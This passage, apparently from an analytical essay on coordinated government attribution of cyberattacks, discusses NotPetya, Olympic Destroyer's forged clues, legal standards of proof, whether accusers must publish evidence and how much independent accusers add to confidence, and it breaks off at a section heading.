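The accusations were also becoming broader. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russian spies at the heart of Putin's malicious regime* (2025) announced new measures against the GRU on 18 July 2025, and the EU and the North Atlantic Council condemned Russia the same day. Agence Europe's *EU and NATO denounce Russia's hybrid activities* reported that the EU's complaint covered sabotage, physical attacks and the manipulation of information as well as hacking. Broad accusations fit the work of intelligence services, which run long campaigns in which individual operations may look minor. They are harder to test than a claim about one piece of malware on one day, because no single piece of evidence can confirm or refute them.

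Coordinated attributions to China now usually take the form of a technical advisory. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries issued one describing how the hackers known as Salt Typhoon had entered telephone companies and other networks around the world. It named three Chinese companies that the agencies said supplied China's intelligence services. An advisory also gives governments that have not joined earlier accusations a quiet way to take part. Italy and Spain, for example, were among the thirteen but do not appear in Kenny's list of earlier accusers and supporters.

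The October 2026 advisory on Integrity Technology Group follows the same pattern. According to ExecutiveGov, the American agencies and their partners said the firm is tied to the Chinese government, builds hacking tools, rents out infrastructure and breaks into networks itself. Most of the advice concerned devices at the edge of a network, which their owners seldom monitor. In September, American agencies had issued a similar warning about Chinese companies accused of copying American AI models by training on their output.

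### The statements of 13 July 2026

The North Atlantic Council condemned Russia on 13 July 2026 as part of a larger response to an attack on Poland's energy grid. The attack failed but, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter. Britain, "together with EU member states", attributed it to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Britain and the EU also imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions.

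The EU made a wider accusation, publicly naming Centre 16 as the controller of several hacking groups, including Turla. This went much further than Britain and the United States had in October 2019, when they would say only that Turla's operators were "suspected to be Russia-based". The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called the announcement a "coordinated attribution" in *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) and held Centre 16 responsible for espionage and for sabotage of critical infrastructure. Its summary does not single out the Polish grid.

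NATO condemned Russia but gave few details. In the *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (NATO, 2026), the allies "strongly condemn" Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" and call them a threat to allied security. But on Russia's links to cyber criminals, they "take note" of what Britain and the EU had said, according to *NATO condemns Russia's 'malicious' cyber activities* (Bir, 2026). The Council acts by consensus, so every ally agreed to this wording, including the United States and members on much better terms with Moscow than Britain. They could all condemn Russia without each confirming that Centre 16 had attacked the Polish grid.

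Two more governments, Poland and Ukraine, then associated themselves with the statement. Poland, whose grid was the target, issued what looks like a supporting statement. Its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) "welcomes" the EU and NATO statements, through which "we expose and condemn" Russia's activities. Poland belongs to both organisations, so it had helped to approve the statements it welcomed. Ukraine joined the NATO statement, although it belongs to neither organisation. Its mission to NATO said the text identified violations of international law, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine joins North Atlantic Council statement condemning Russia's malicious cyber activity*. However, the passages that Bir quotes accuse Russia of disregarding agreed norms.

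A technical advisory on Centre 16's methods also appeared. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* reports that 18 agencies from 12 countries signed it, and that the hackers were getting into critical infrastructure through compromised routers.

The number of accusers on 13 July therefore depends on the document. Twelve countries signed the advisory. Britain and the EU's members make 28, and all EU and NATO members plus Ukraine make 37. Any of these numbers would be correct, though only the 28 are said to have attributed the attack on the grid.

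### Who takes part

Kenny lists seven coordinated attributions between December 2017 and October 2019. Twenty-one states appear in them, but only eight made an accusation in their own name.

| State | As accuser | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, United States | 7 | 0 |
| Australia | 5 | 0 |
| Canada | 3 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 2 | 2 |
| Denmark | 1 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 1 |
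| Japan, Estonia, Finland, Norway, Sweden | 0 | 3 |
| Latvia, Poland, Romania | 0 | 2 |
| Czechia, France, Lithuania, Slovakia, Ukraine | 0 | 1 |

Britain and the United States took part in all seven cases and were the only participants in two. Japan was the only participant from outside Europe and the Five Eyes.

The group has grown since then, mainly because the EU and NATO now speak for all their members. All EU and NATO members, plus Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Ukraine and Georgia, make a total of about forty governments, or roughly a fifth of UN members. This count is generous, because some of these governments have only refrained from objecting in Brussels.

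Even close partners differ greatly in how often they make public attributions. Of the 164 that Rupp and Paulus collected, the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan six. The American total includes criminal charges and sanctions, which the Justice Department and the Treasury use routinely. The Justice Department first attributed an operation through criminal charges in 2014, when it charged five Chinese military hackers.

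Kenny's list contains no state from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia, and the later ministerial statements did little to change that. Attacks still occur in at least some of these regions. The American agencies said the Integrity Technology advisory drew on activity seen in Africa and Southeast Asia as well as North America.

Governments rarely explain why they have kept quiet, but several reasons are plausible. They may be unable to check the evidence, depend on the accused state for trade, loans or weapons, or have a policy of staying out of quarrels between great powers. According to Rupp and Paulus, any accuser also risks giving away intelligence and provoking the state it names. A government that spies on others in the same way may prefer not to draw attention to the practice.

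A government's silence doesn't reliably show what it believes. Some governments that said nothing about NotPetya may have been quite sure that Russia was responsible.

### China's accusations against the United States

States that Western governments often accuse have begun to make accusations of their own. Rupp and Paulus date China's first public attributions to 2020, and mention its later claim that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hacked a Chinese military research university. In June 2023, Russia's FSB accused the NSA of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats.

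China often makes these claims while answering Western ones. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American critical infrastructure. *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the American claim disinformation spread for political purposes. He then accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time, and complained that the US government had not responded to this or any other such case. He ended by calling for dialogue "on an equal footing". Russia's embassy in London had answered the NotPetya accusation in much the same way.

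China and the United States are accusing each other of much the same thing. Lin said the United States was preparing for "large-scale sabotage" by placing itself inside Chinese infrastructure. In October an official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA said hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure so they could disrupt it later. Both claims could well be true, since military planners on each side have an obvious reason to prepare.

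An official accusation does not settle the matter, because if the American government's word were enough to establish a fact, China's would be too. A neutral country needs some other reason to believe one of them, such as better evidence or a better record. It might also be swayed by how many governments are on one side. The West has a clear advantage there, because China appears to have made its accusations without partners. But China has no intelligence alliance like the Five Eyes, so it would find it harder to assemble a group of accusers even when its evidence was good.

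### Whether this is general state practice

How widespread the practice is matters to lawyers because states can create binding rules without a treaty. These rules, called customary international law, form when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they believe the law requires or permits it. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that state practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but need not be universal. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice also looked for participation by states whose interests were specially affected.

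Coordinated attribution does badly on most of these tests. It is frequent, but about forty governments from one network of alliances are not representative of the world's 193 states. Russia and China are certainly specially affected, and both reject the accusations made against them. The silence of the remaining states is weak evidence of acceptance. Silence can count as acceptance when a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction, but a Danish statement about a Russian attack on Ukraine does not require an answer from Peru, for example.

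The practice is not very consistent either. Rupp and Paulus compared how the four countries they studied publish attributions and found only limited convergence, although the four are close partners. Some states have asked for common guidance or responded to proposals for an international attribution mechanism. In 2021, UN members agreed only that future work "could also consider" how to build common understandings on attribution.

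There is a more basic difficulty, which is that it is unclear what the custom would be. A government needs no special permission to accuse another, so repeated accusations do not establish a right that states lacked before. To give collective naming legal force, states would have to accept a rule that other governments may, or must, treat a joint attribution as proof. None of the statements described here claims this. The accusers present their conclusions as their own judgements, and their allies often avoid adopting them. Coordinated attribution is best described as a regular diplomatic habit of Western states and some of their partners. (The statements might still be evidence of what these governments think the rules on cyber operations are, which is a different use of them.)

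### Deciding whether to accuse publicly

Governments that publicly attribute cyber operations do not all agree that they should always do so. In 2018 the Dutch defence ministry argued that an "active political attribution policy" would help deter attackers, who would calculate differently if they could not remain anonymous. But Egloff and Smeets (2021) argue in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that more public attribution is not always better, and that a government should decide what it wants to achieve before it names anyone.

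A government might make a public attribution to mark some behaviour as unacceptable or to deter it. It might also hope to slow hackers down by making them spend time on new tools, or to frighten network owners into installing security updates. A joint accusation can also unite allies and prepare them for a common response. A successful attribution makes the agencies behind it look competent, which Egloff and Smeets note may help with their budgets.

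These aims can conflict. Network owners need technical details, but publishing them shows the hackers what the accuser can see. The hackers may then change their methods or suspend their activity, and the accuser loses a source of intelligence. An allied agency secretly following the same group may lose one too, which is a good reason for governments to consult each other even if they do not intend to issue a joint statement. Exposure does not always reduce intelligence, because hackers who rush to clean up afterward sometimes reveal more about themselves.

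Little systematic evidence exists on whether public attribution works. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public disclosures "unequivocally failed" if their purpose was to deter, but did cause the groups to pause their activity. The sample is small, and the groups may have paused for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that interrupting hackers' activity is a more realistic aim than deterring it.

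Egloff and Smeets argue that exposure hurts attackers most when it reveals advanced tools that nobody knew about, and that a group using public tools loses little. NotPetya spread with publicly available tools, and security companies had analyzed it months before governments publicly blamed Russia, so the attribution could do little harm of this kind. The case for naming Russia had to rest on the effects on norms and alliances, or on penalties to follow.

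NotPetya, a destructive program that shut down hospitals, was better suited to setting norms than several later cases. APT10, SolarWinds, the Exchange break-ins and Salt Typhoon were all mainly espionage. Most states spy, and international law does little to prohibit peacetime espionage, so Egloff and Smeets advise governments not to begin with espionage cases if they want to teach others what is unacceptable.

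It also matters who is accused. A state that wants to be seen as law-abiding suffers when it is caught, but one that likes being known for ignoring the rules may welcome the publicity. Friendly governments also hack each other, usually to spy, and have good reason to keep this private.

A government that joins an attribution at an ally's request shows solidarity and can expect help when it is the victim. It also vouches for evidence that it may not have seen and risks retaliation over an attack that did it no harm. New Zealand's endorsement of its partners' finding on NotPetya was a sensible compromise. Egloff and Smeets recommend "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", meaning that a government should keep its goal constant and reassess the risks each time.

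Governments cannot always choose when to attribute an operation publicly. On 11 October 2026 hackers turned up the temperature in commercial refrigerators across France, spoiling food at hundreds of shops and starting at least 15 fires. On 9 November French officials blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*, the announcement came minutes after Reuters revealed that investigators suspected Iran, and Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion at least two weeks earlier. Egloff and Smeets had warned that companies and journalists may publish before a government is ready.

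France accused Iran without other governments joining it, though it was not the only victim. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that shops in Sweden and Ireland had suffered similar attacks the week before, and that food had spoiled in the same way at stores on American military bases over the summer. American officials reportedly suspected Iran as well. The United States makes such accusations more often than any other country, but the Pentagon had not even confirmed that the disruption at the bases was a cyberattack, and its inspector general's office would not discuss an open investigation.

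Euronews' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless accusations' on fridge cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Iran dismissed the French charge. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, summoned the Iranian ambassador and threatened further EU sanctions. France could accuse Iran by itself, but it would need the agreement of the other 26 EU members to impose those sanctions.

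## How sure governments are, and what agreement among them adds

France's partners in the EU have to decide how far to trust a conclusion that French investigators reached. The governments that joined the NotPetya accusation in 2018 faced the same kind of decision about British and American intelligence. How much trust is sensible depends on how strong the accuser's reasoning is and how much of it others can check. It also depends on where the other accusers got their information, because five governments relying on the same intelligence report know little more than one of them does.

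### From traces on a computer to a government

Investigators of a cyberattack may be looking for a machine, a person or the party ultimately responsible. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) treats these as separate problems, and solving one may not help much with the next. During NotPetya the attackers controlled a machine in France, but nobody concluded that France was behind the attack.

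Attribution usually starts with the attackers' tools and infrastructure. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea because lines of code, encryption methods and ways of deleting data matched those in earlier North Korean attacks, and because the hackers had used some of the same infrastructure. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, recounts that security specialists objected that this showed only a resemblance, which another country could have faked. The FBI then added that the hackers had mistakenly revealed internet addresses that only North Korea used. This was much better evidence, because copying someone's code is easier than sending traffic from inside their network.

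Comparisons of this kind depend on past operations. The FBI's argument from code was only as reliable as the earlier conclusion that North Korea had written the code used for comparison. ESET likewise connected NotPetya to attacks it had already studied. An error in an early case can therefore lead to errors in later ones.

Investigators also look at habits. Several American indictments cite the hours at which hackers worked, in one case office hours in Shanghai. But such clues are weak by themselves. The Cipher Brief imagines an operation that took place during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, on a Cyrillic keyboard, and rightly concludes that this would not be enough. Any hacker in Russia could leave the same traces, with or without the government's support, and so could a foreigner pretending to be Russian. (Moscow also keeps the same time as Istanbul and Nairobi.)

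Linking a group to a state usually takes other kinds of intelligence, such as intercepted messages or informants. Sometimes it takes luck, as when Dutch officers caught four GRU men with their equipment in The Hague. Identifying the state can be easier than identifying the group. In January 2022, hackers released a destructive program called WhisperGate in Ukraine. ESET connected it to Sandworm, while Microsoft eventually attributed it to a different group within the same Russian agency, the GRU.

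The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, explains in *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) that an attribution is usually a series of judgements. Analysts ask whether the incident was isolated, who probably did it and why, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. They may be much surer of some answers than of others. If an analyst is 95 per cent sure that Sandworm released a program, and separately 95 per cent sure that Sandworm is a GRU unit, the chance that both are true is only about 90 per cent.

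The last step is the political decision to publish, which doesn't make the conclusion any more likely to be true. In October 2016 American agencies announced that they were confident Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee (DNC), but, as Banks (2017) notes in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, they gave no evidence. Such announcements used to be rare. Axios counted only three foreign hacking campaigns that President Obama had attributed, a number that President Trump had nearly matched in about a year. (The three leave out Sony, which Obama's FBI had blamed on North Korea.)

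Officials choose which conclusions to announce, so the public ones are probably better supported than average. Rob Joyce, then cybersecurity director of the NSA, put the confidence behind White House attributions from Sony to NotPetya at "100 percent", according to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. He also acknowledged that complete confidence is hard to achieve, so he presumably meant that the White House waits until its agencies have no serious doubts. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because governments don't publish how often such conclusions turn out to be wrong.

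### False clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, six days before Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Their program, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, took down the Games' website and wireless network. Investigators soon noticed similarities to the work of Lazarus, the North Korean group that several governments had blamed for WannaCry two months earlier. Other researchers found code they associated with Chinese groups, and the program used stolen passwords to spread, much as NotPetya had.

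The most persuasive clue was a "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools insert in a program to list the tools used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. Most programmers never look at this record, so the match seemed to be strong evidence that Lazarus was responsible. But researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the header with the rest of the program and found that it must be false, because it listed older tools than those that had built the program. Someone had copied it from the Lazarus program, apparently hoping that investigators would find it.

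The American prosecutors who blamed NotPetya on the GRU's Unit 74455 in 2020 blamed the same unit for this attack.

The political background had suggested from the start that North Korea was not responsible. Kim Jong Un had sent his sister to the ceremony, while the Olympic authorities had barred Russia from competing under its own flag because of doping. Motive is a poor substitute for evidence, since several countries may have one, but here it was a good reason to examine a convenient clue more closely.

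A clue supports an accusation only if it is more likely to appear when the accusation is true than when it is false. A matching header is strong evidence that Lazarus was responsible as long as nobody thinks of forging one. It is much weaker evidence once forgery is a realistic possibility, because anyone trying to frame North Korea would leave the same header. Publishing a group's characteristic traces helps other investigators recognise the group, but it also shows impostors what to copy.

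Kevin Mandia, the head of the security company Mandiant, thought that states might avoid such tricks because they did not want everyone to start using them, SC Magazine reports. If the American charges are right, the GRU used them anyway. The hackers behind WhisperGate also left messages on Ukrainian government websites suggesting that they were Polish. The disguise was crude, but it may have been good enough. The Cipher Brief argues that false clues are often meant to mislead the public more than intelligence services, which have other sources. If enough people doubt an attribution, their government will find it harder to respond.

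### What the confidence levels mean

Intelligence agencies use two scales that are easy to confuse. One expresses how likely it is that something happened, in words such as "likely" or "almost certainly". The other expresses how confident the analysts are in that judgement, usually as low, moderate or high. Their confidence depends on the quality of their evidence and reasoning. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same figure with low confidence.

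The British statement on NotPetya gave a probability, "almost certainly", but no confidence level. On the scale British analysts now use, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 per cent, and "highly likely", the phrase the government had used for WannaCry, means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. In October 2018 Britain's NCSC gave both a probability and a confidence level when it assessed "with high confidence that the GRU was almost certainly responsible" for hacking the DNC.

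In September 2018 ODNI published a short guide to attributing cyber operations. ODNI told analysts to consider the attackers' habits, infrastructure, malware and intent, along with reports from outside sources such as security companies. It ranked habits first because they are harder to change than tools. The guide also defined confidence levels. Eichensehr quotes its definition of high confidence as evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence requires "clear and convincing" evidence, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps.

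Two of these definitions borrow their wording from American courts, but analysts don't apply them as a court would. Eichensehr points out that the agencies may not mean the same thing by the words as courts do, and no judge reviews what they conclude. A jury hears the defence attack the evidence before deciding whether any doubt is reasonable, whereas analysts are supposed to test alternative explanations themselves.

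The CIA's reported "high" confidence about NotPetya predates the guide by months, so the definition of 2018 may not describe what the agency meant.

Competent agencies can also interpret the same evidence differently. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA assessed with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the American election. They also agreed that he had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances, but according to ODNI, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this and the NSA only moderate confidence. That judgement was about Putin's aims, which are harder to establish than his officers' actions.

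### Standards of proof

Lawyers have their own scale, and the table lists its main standards, starting with the easiest to meet. The first two come from American domestic law.

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Reasonable grounds for thinking that the target meets the criteria | US sanctions |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | US indictments |
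| Prima facie evidence | Enough to establish a fact unless the other side rebuts it | Some international proceedings |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Many civil cases |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Some justifications of force in self-defence |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No rational doubt | Criminal convictions |

The International Court of Justice has never settled on one standard of proof. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), a genocide case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, which Chen and colleagues regard as close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard is presumably lower for lesser wrongs, but the Court has not said how much lower. Eichensehr notes that the Court seems to have used different standards within one judgment in a 2005 case between the Congo and Uganda.

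The Court also held in the genocide case that, as a general proposition, it could give no weight to charges in an indictment, because they are allegations by one party. It was discussing an international prosecutor, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a national one. If Ukraine could somehow bring Russia before the Court over NotPetya, it would need much more than the American indictment of the six GRU officers, because the accuser bears the burden of proof. Chen and colleagues find no rule in existing law that shifts this burden to the state whose computers launched an attack, though some writers would prefer one because that state has better access to the facts.

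An accuser might have obtained its evidence by hacking the accused. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice condemned Britain for sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission, but still relied on what the minesweepers had found. Chen and colleagues disagree about whether a government may likewise base a public attribution on unlawfully obtained evidence. The Chinese lawyers in the group would not allow it, but the Europeans would if the attribution was correct and the government also answered for how it got the evidence.

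Most accusations never reach a court, and governments describe the standard for their own decisions only loosely. The United States has said that a state must act reasonably under the circumstances. Britain has said that a victim must be "confident" before it responds. Estonia requires reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil has warned that the difficulty of attributing cyber operations does not justify a lower standard. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre, lists factors that bear on reasonableness, including how reliable, direct and specific the information is. It also suggests that a government should be surer of its evidence when the breach is graver, because it may then respond more forcefully. But it concedes that the victim of a very serious attack may be less able to gather good evidence before it has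 to act.

Davis (2022), in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, argues that the law on countermeasures is stricter than this, tolerating no mistakes and in effect holding states to proof beyond reasonable doubt. He is partly right, because a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a wrongful act, however careful it was. But a state can be liable for its mistakes without being required to be certain before it acts. A government that is 90 per cent sure may decide to take the risk, and if it is right about both the culprit and the breach, its earlier uncertainty does not make the countermeasures unlawful. Estonia's test describes how a responsible government should decide, while Davis's argument is about the consequences of deciding wrongly.

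### Whether accusers must publish their evidence

An accuser can have overwhelming evidence and keep all of it secret. In 2015 the UN experts who drafted the cyber norms wrote that accusations that a state committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated", which falls short of a legal obligation. They added that tracing an activity to a state's territory or equipment may not be enough to attribute it to that state. They did not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or whether it must show that evidence to anyone.

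The United States, Britain and France all had experts in that group. All three, along with the Netherlands and Canada, have since denied that international law obliges them to publish the evidence behind an attribution. American officials call publication a "policy choice". Chen and colleagues found that no state with a published position on how international law applies in cyberspace accepts a legal duty to disclose. Russia comes nearest. It has argued that accusers should not publicly blame a state unless they supply the necessary technical evidence. Germany thinks that explaining an allegation makes it more legitimate, but leaves the decision to the accuser.

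Eichensehr accepts the American, British, French and Dutch governments' view that international law does not currently require states to publish evidence for their attributions, at least for operations less serious than an armed attack, but she wants states to change the law. Western governments already publish some evidence in many cases, and a consistent practice can become customary law if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. She considers the four governments shortsighted for insisting that they publish voluntarily, because this prevents the practice from becoming law.

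She proposes requiring a government that publicly accuses another state to give enough evidence for others to cross-check the accusation. Outsiders might repeat the analysis from the published material or combine it with their own information. Her model is Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1, a Chinese military hacking group, which explained how the company had identified the group's members and included technical appendices that others could use. CrowdStrike's attribution of the DNC hack also met this standard, because other companies analysed the malware and confirmed the conclusion.

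At a minimum, the evidence would have to make the accusation more likely than not to be true, and others would have to be able to verify it. This would apply even if the accuser planned only to name the culprit. Grave accusations would have to meet a higher standard.

Her most interesting argument is that unsupported accusations can distort rules as they develop. Suppose a city loses power and its government, without giving evidence, falsely blames a cyberattack by a rival. The rival cannot refute the accusation because there is no evidence to examine. The accuser can then claim that states do attack power grids, and cite this "practice" to justify attacking one itself. If states had to support their accusations, others would have a reason to ignore this one when working out what states actually do. The danger is greatest while the rules are still unsettled, as they are for much of what states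 do in cyberspace.

Publishing evidence can expose the source that supplied it. ODNI explains that American agencies can rarely reveal the full basis of their conclusions without endangering their ability to collect intelligence later.

Eichensehr accepts that some attributions would have to remain private. But she points to detailed American indictments as proof that governments can often give evidence without exposing much, and suggests that they could also use the work of private companies. This answers only part of the objection. Governments publish detailed evidence when it is relatively safe to do so, so we can infer little from the published cases about what would be possible in the others. Even a detailed accusation may not explain how the government reached its conclusion. The American indictment of 2020, for example, names officers, dates and a building, but not how prosecutors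 know that those officers did what it describes.

NotPetya shows how much outside researchers can check, and where their checking is limited. The program was on thousands of computers, so researchers anywhere could examine it and test ESET's comparison with earlier attacks. They could therefore check the forensic connection to Sandworm in 2017, before any Western government had published an attribution. They could not check in the same way whether Sandworm was part of the GRU, which a legal case against Russia would have to establish. A disclosure rule would be most useful for this second claim, although it is also the one about which governments have the most to keep secret.

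The proposal has other drawbacks. States with weak cyber agencies would find it harder to accuse anyone. Eichensehr would address this partly through an international body that helped victims investigate. Governments could also avoid the rule by charging a hacker without mentioning the state behind him, and accusers can fabricate the evidence they publish. She would accept fewer attributions if they were more credible, and the Olympic case gives her view some support. The false header fooled people at first, but outside researchers exposed it because they could examine the program themselves.

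She also warns governments that refusing to set a standard may leave them with a stricter one. Security companies publish so much technical detail that the public may come to expect as much from ministers, just as television dramas supposedly make jurors expect too much forensic evidence. That would put political pressure on governments even if the law never changed.

### How much a second accuser adds

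When the evidence is secret, outsiders may count accusers instead. Whether this makes sense depends on whether the accusers reached their conclusions independently. A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate this.

Suppose a neutral government initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Russia carried out an attack. It knows of an agency that would blame Russia in 80 of every 100 cases in which Russia was guilty, and in 20 of every 100 in which it was innocent. The agency is thus four times as likely to blame Russia if Russia is guilty. In 200 such cases, half of them Russia's work, the agency would blame Russia correctly in 80 and wrongly in 20. If the agency blames Russia, the probability that Russia is guilty therefore rises to 80 per cent.

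Now suppose that a second agency, equally good, investigates independently. Both would blame Russia in 64 of the 100 guilty cases but in only 4 of the 100 innocent ones. The probability rises to 64 out of 68, about 94 per cent. In general, each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

odds after *n* independent reports = starting odds × 4ⁿ

| Who has reported | Odds that the accusation is true | Probability |
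|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One agency | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent agencies | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Five independent agencies | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Five governments repeating one agency's report | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If five governments repeat the same report, the attribution is no more likely to be correct than when only the first had made it, because if the report is wrong, all five are wrong.

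A more sceptical observer, who started at 10 per cent, would reach only 31 per cent after one report but 99 per cent after five independent ones. Independent evidence can therefore persuade people who start with very different opinions of the accuser and the accused. Hearing the same report five times should leave the sceptic at 31 per cent.

Real coordination usually falls between these extremes. An ally may have no evidence of its own but examine the original intelligence before it agrees. Suppose it would endorse a correct report 95 per cent of the time and a mistaken one 70 per cent of the time, since a mistake that convinced the first agency will often convince the second. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds by 95/70, or about 1.36, and raises the probability from 80 to 84 per cent. This modest gain depends on the ally's willingness to disagree, because the endorsement of an ally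 that would endorse any report adds no evidence. The NSA's lower confidence about Putin's motives shows that a partner is sometimes willing to disagree.

Czechia was unusually frank when it joined the condemnation of Russia in February 2020 over the attack on Georgian websites. Eichensehr quotes its foreign ministry, which admitted that it did not have "the primary forensic evidence" but saw no reason to doubt its allies. The statement showed solidarity and trust, but it added almost no evidence that Russia was responsible.

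Separate investigations may not be independent either. Five agencies could have examined Olympic Destroyer without speaking to each other and all blamed North Korea because of the same forged header. Agreement adds more when the accusers have different kinds of evidence, for example if one has the malware and another has an informant, because one trick is less likely to deceive both.

A single report can also be stronger evidence than several weaker ones. If an agency had a recording of GRU officers discussing the attack, its report might be a hundred times more likely if the accusation was true than if it was false, which would raise the probability from 50 to 99 per cent. Governments that shared such a recording would have excellent grounds for a joint accusation. But outsiders who saw only the number of accusers could not tell whether the governments had shared strong evidence or had all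 repeated a guess.

### The evidence behind the NotPetya statements

Most of the governments that made statements about NotPetya in February 2018 added little independent evidence, judging by those statements. New Zealand and the Baltic states relied on others. Canada and Australia cited work by their own agencies, but neither blamed the Russian military.

That leaves Britain, the United States and Denmark. On the invented figures, three fully independent reports would bring the probability to about 98 per cent, while a single shared assessment would leave it at 80. The three reports were probably only partly independent. British and American agencies share much of their intelligence, and the Danish minister credited British agencies as well as his own. Each country may still have had evidence the others lacked, but none of them said so. The number of governments, thirteen, is therefore a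 poor guide to how strong the evidence was.

The private research is a better reason to believe the accusation than agreement among governments. ESET and FireEye worked from the malware and from victims' computers, and others could check their reasoning. The intelligence agencies surely read these findings, so the official assessments partly overlap with them, but secret intelligence about the GRU would be a different kind of evidence. Forensic evidence that points to Sandworm and separate intelligence that places Sandworm inside the GRU support the accusation much better than another foreign ministry's endorsement does.

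Russia's denial should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it was responsible, because Russia would have denied the attack either way. An endorsement by a government that would have supported its allies anyway is no more informative. Accusers could make their statements more informative, without revealing secrets, by disclosing whether they collected evidence themselves, reviewed a partner's evidence or took the partner's word. New Zealand came close to doing this in 2018, so its statement is easier to weigh than the White House's, which gave no source.

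## Whether naming the author also establishes a breach

Even conclusive proof that the GRU released NotPetya would show only whose act it was. Anyone who wants to treat the February statements as establishing a violation too has to argue roughly as follows:

1. No court can make Russia appear before it, so each state has to judge for itself whether another has wronged it, and bears the risk of judging badly.
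2. A judgement that many states share carries more weight than the judgement of one.
3. In February 2018 many states judged that Russia had broken a rule.
4. Other states can therefore treat the breach as established for working purposes.

The fairly modest conclusion is that a government deciding, say, whether to suspend an agreement with Moscow could start from what the accusers had concluded, without having to work out the law again. It does not extend to the claim that the statements bind Russia.

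### Each state as its own judge

International law supports the starting point. In 1978 a tribunal in an air routes dispute between France and the United States held that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" in relation to other states, unless a treaty provides otherwise.

However, the accused state has the same freedom. Russia may decide that NotPetya was lawful even if Ukraine decides otherwise, and neither decision binds the other state. A third state that suspended a treaty with Russia, relying on the February statements, would also be acting at its own risk. If the matter reached a tribunal, the judges would ask whether Russia was responsible and whether the attack was a breach, and the third state would have a weak defence if it argued only that thirteen governments had thought so.

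Some of those governments also had no legal claim of their own. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that has suffered no injury can hold another responsible only for breaching an obligation owed to a group of states or to the international community as a whole. States disagree about whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that it may, and France rejected the idea the same year. New Zealand reported no direct impact, which might make it a more impartial judge than Ukraine but also gave it much less right to act on its judgement.

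A state that wants to make a legal claim must notify the other state of it, and before taking countermeasures it must normally call on that state to stop or make amends. ICDS's *Responding to “the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History”* (2018), a commentary from an Estonian think tank, listed these conditions a week after the announcements. Britain did not try to meet them in its statement. According to the UK Foreign Office, Lord Ahmad called on Russia to be "the responsible member of the international community it claims to be", which is an appeal to Russia's reputation. He demanded no compensation and cited no obligation for Russia to resume performing.

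### What agreement adds on a question of law

States make international law partly through what they accept, so their agreement can help change the law, though it has no effect on whether the GRU carried out an attack. If a hundred governments read a British memorandum and agreed that wiping another country's computers is unlawful, they would help make it unlawful, even if none of them had considered the question before.

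The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning. Consistent statements about what the UN Charter prohibits in cyberspace could therefore influence what the Charter means.

The premise about shared judgements is stronger for law than for facts, but it applies only if governments say what they think the rule is. A wide range of governments must do so, because nearly every state is a party to the UN Charter and the accusers of 2018 came from one network of alliances. States can also agree on a rule without agreeing that a particular attack broke it.

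### What the February statements said about the law

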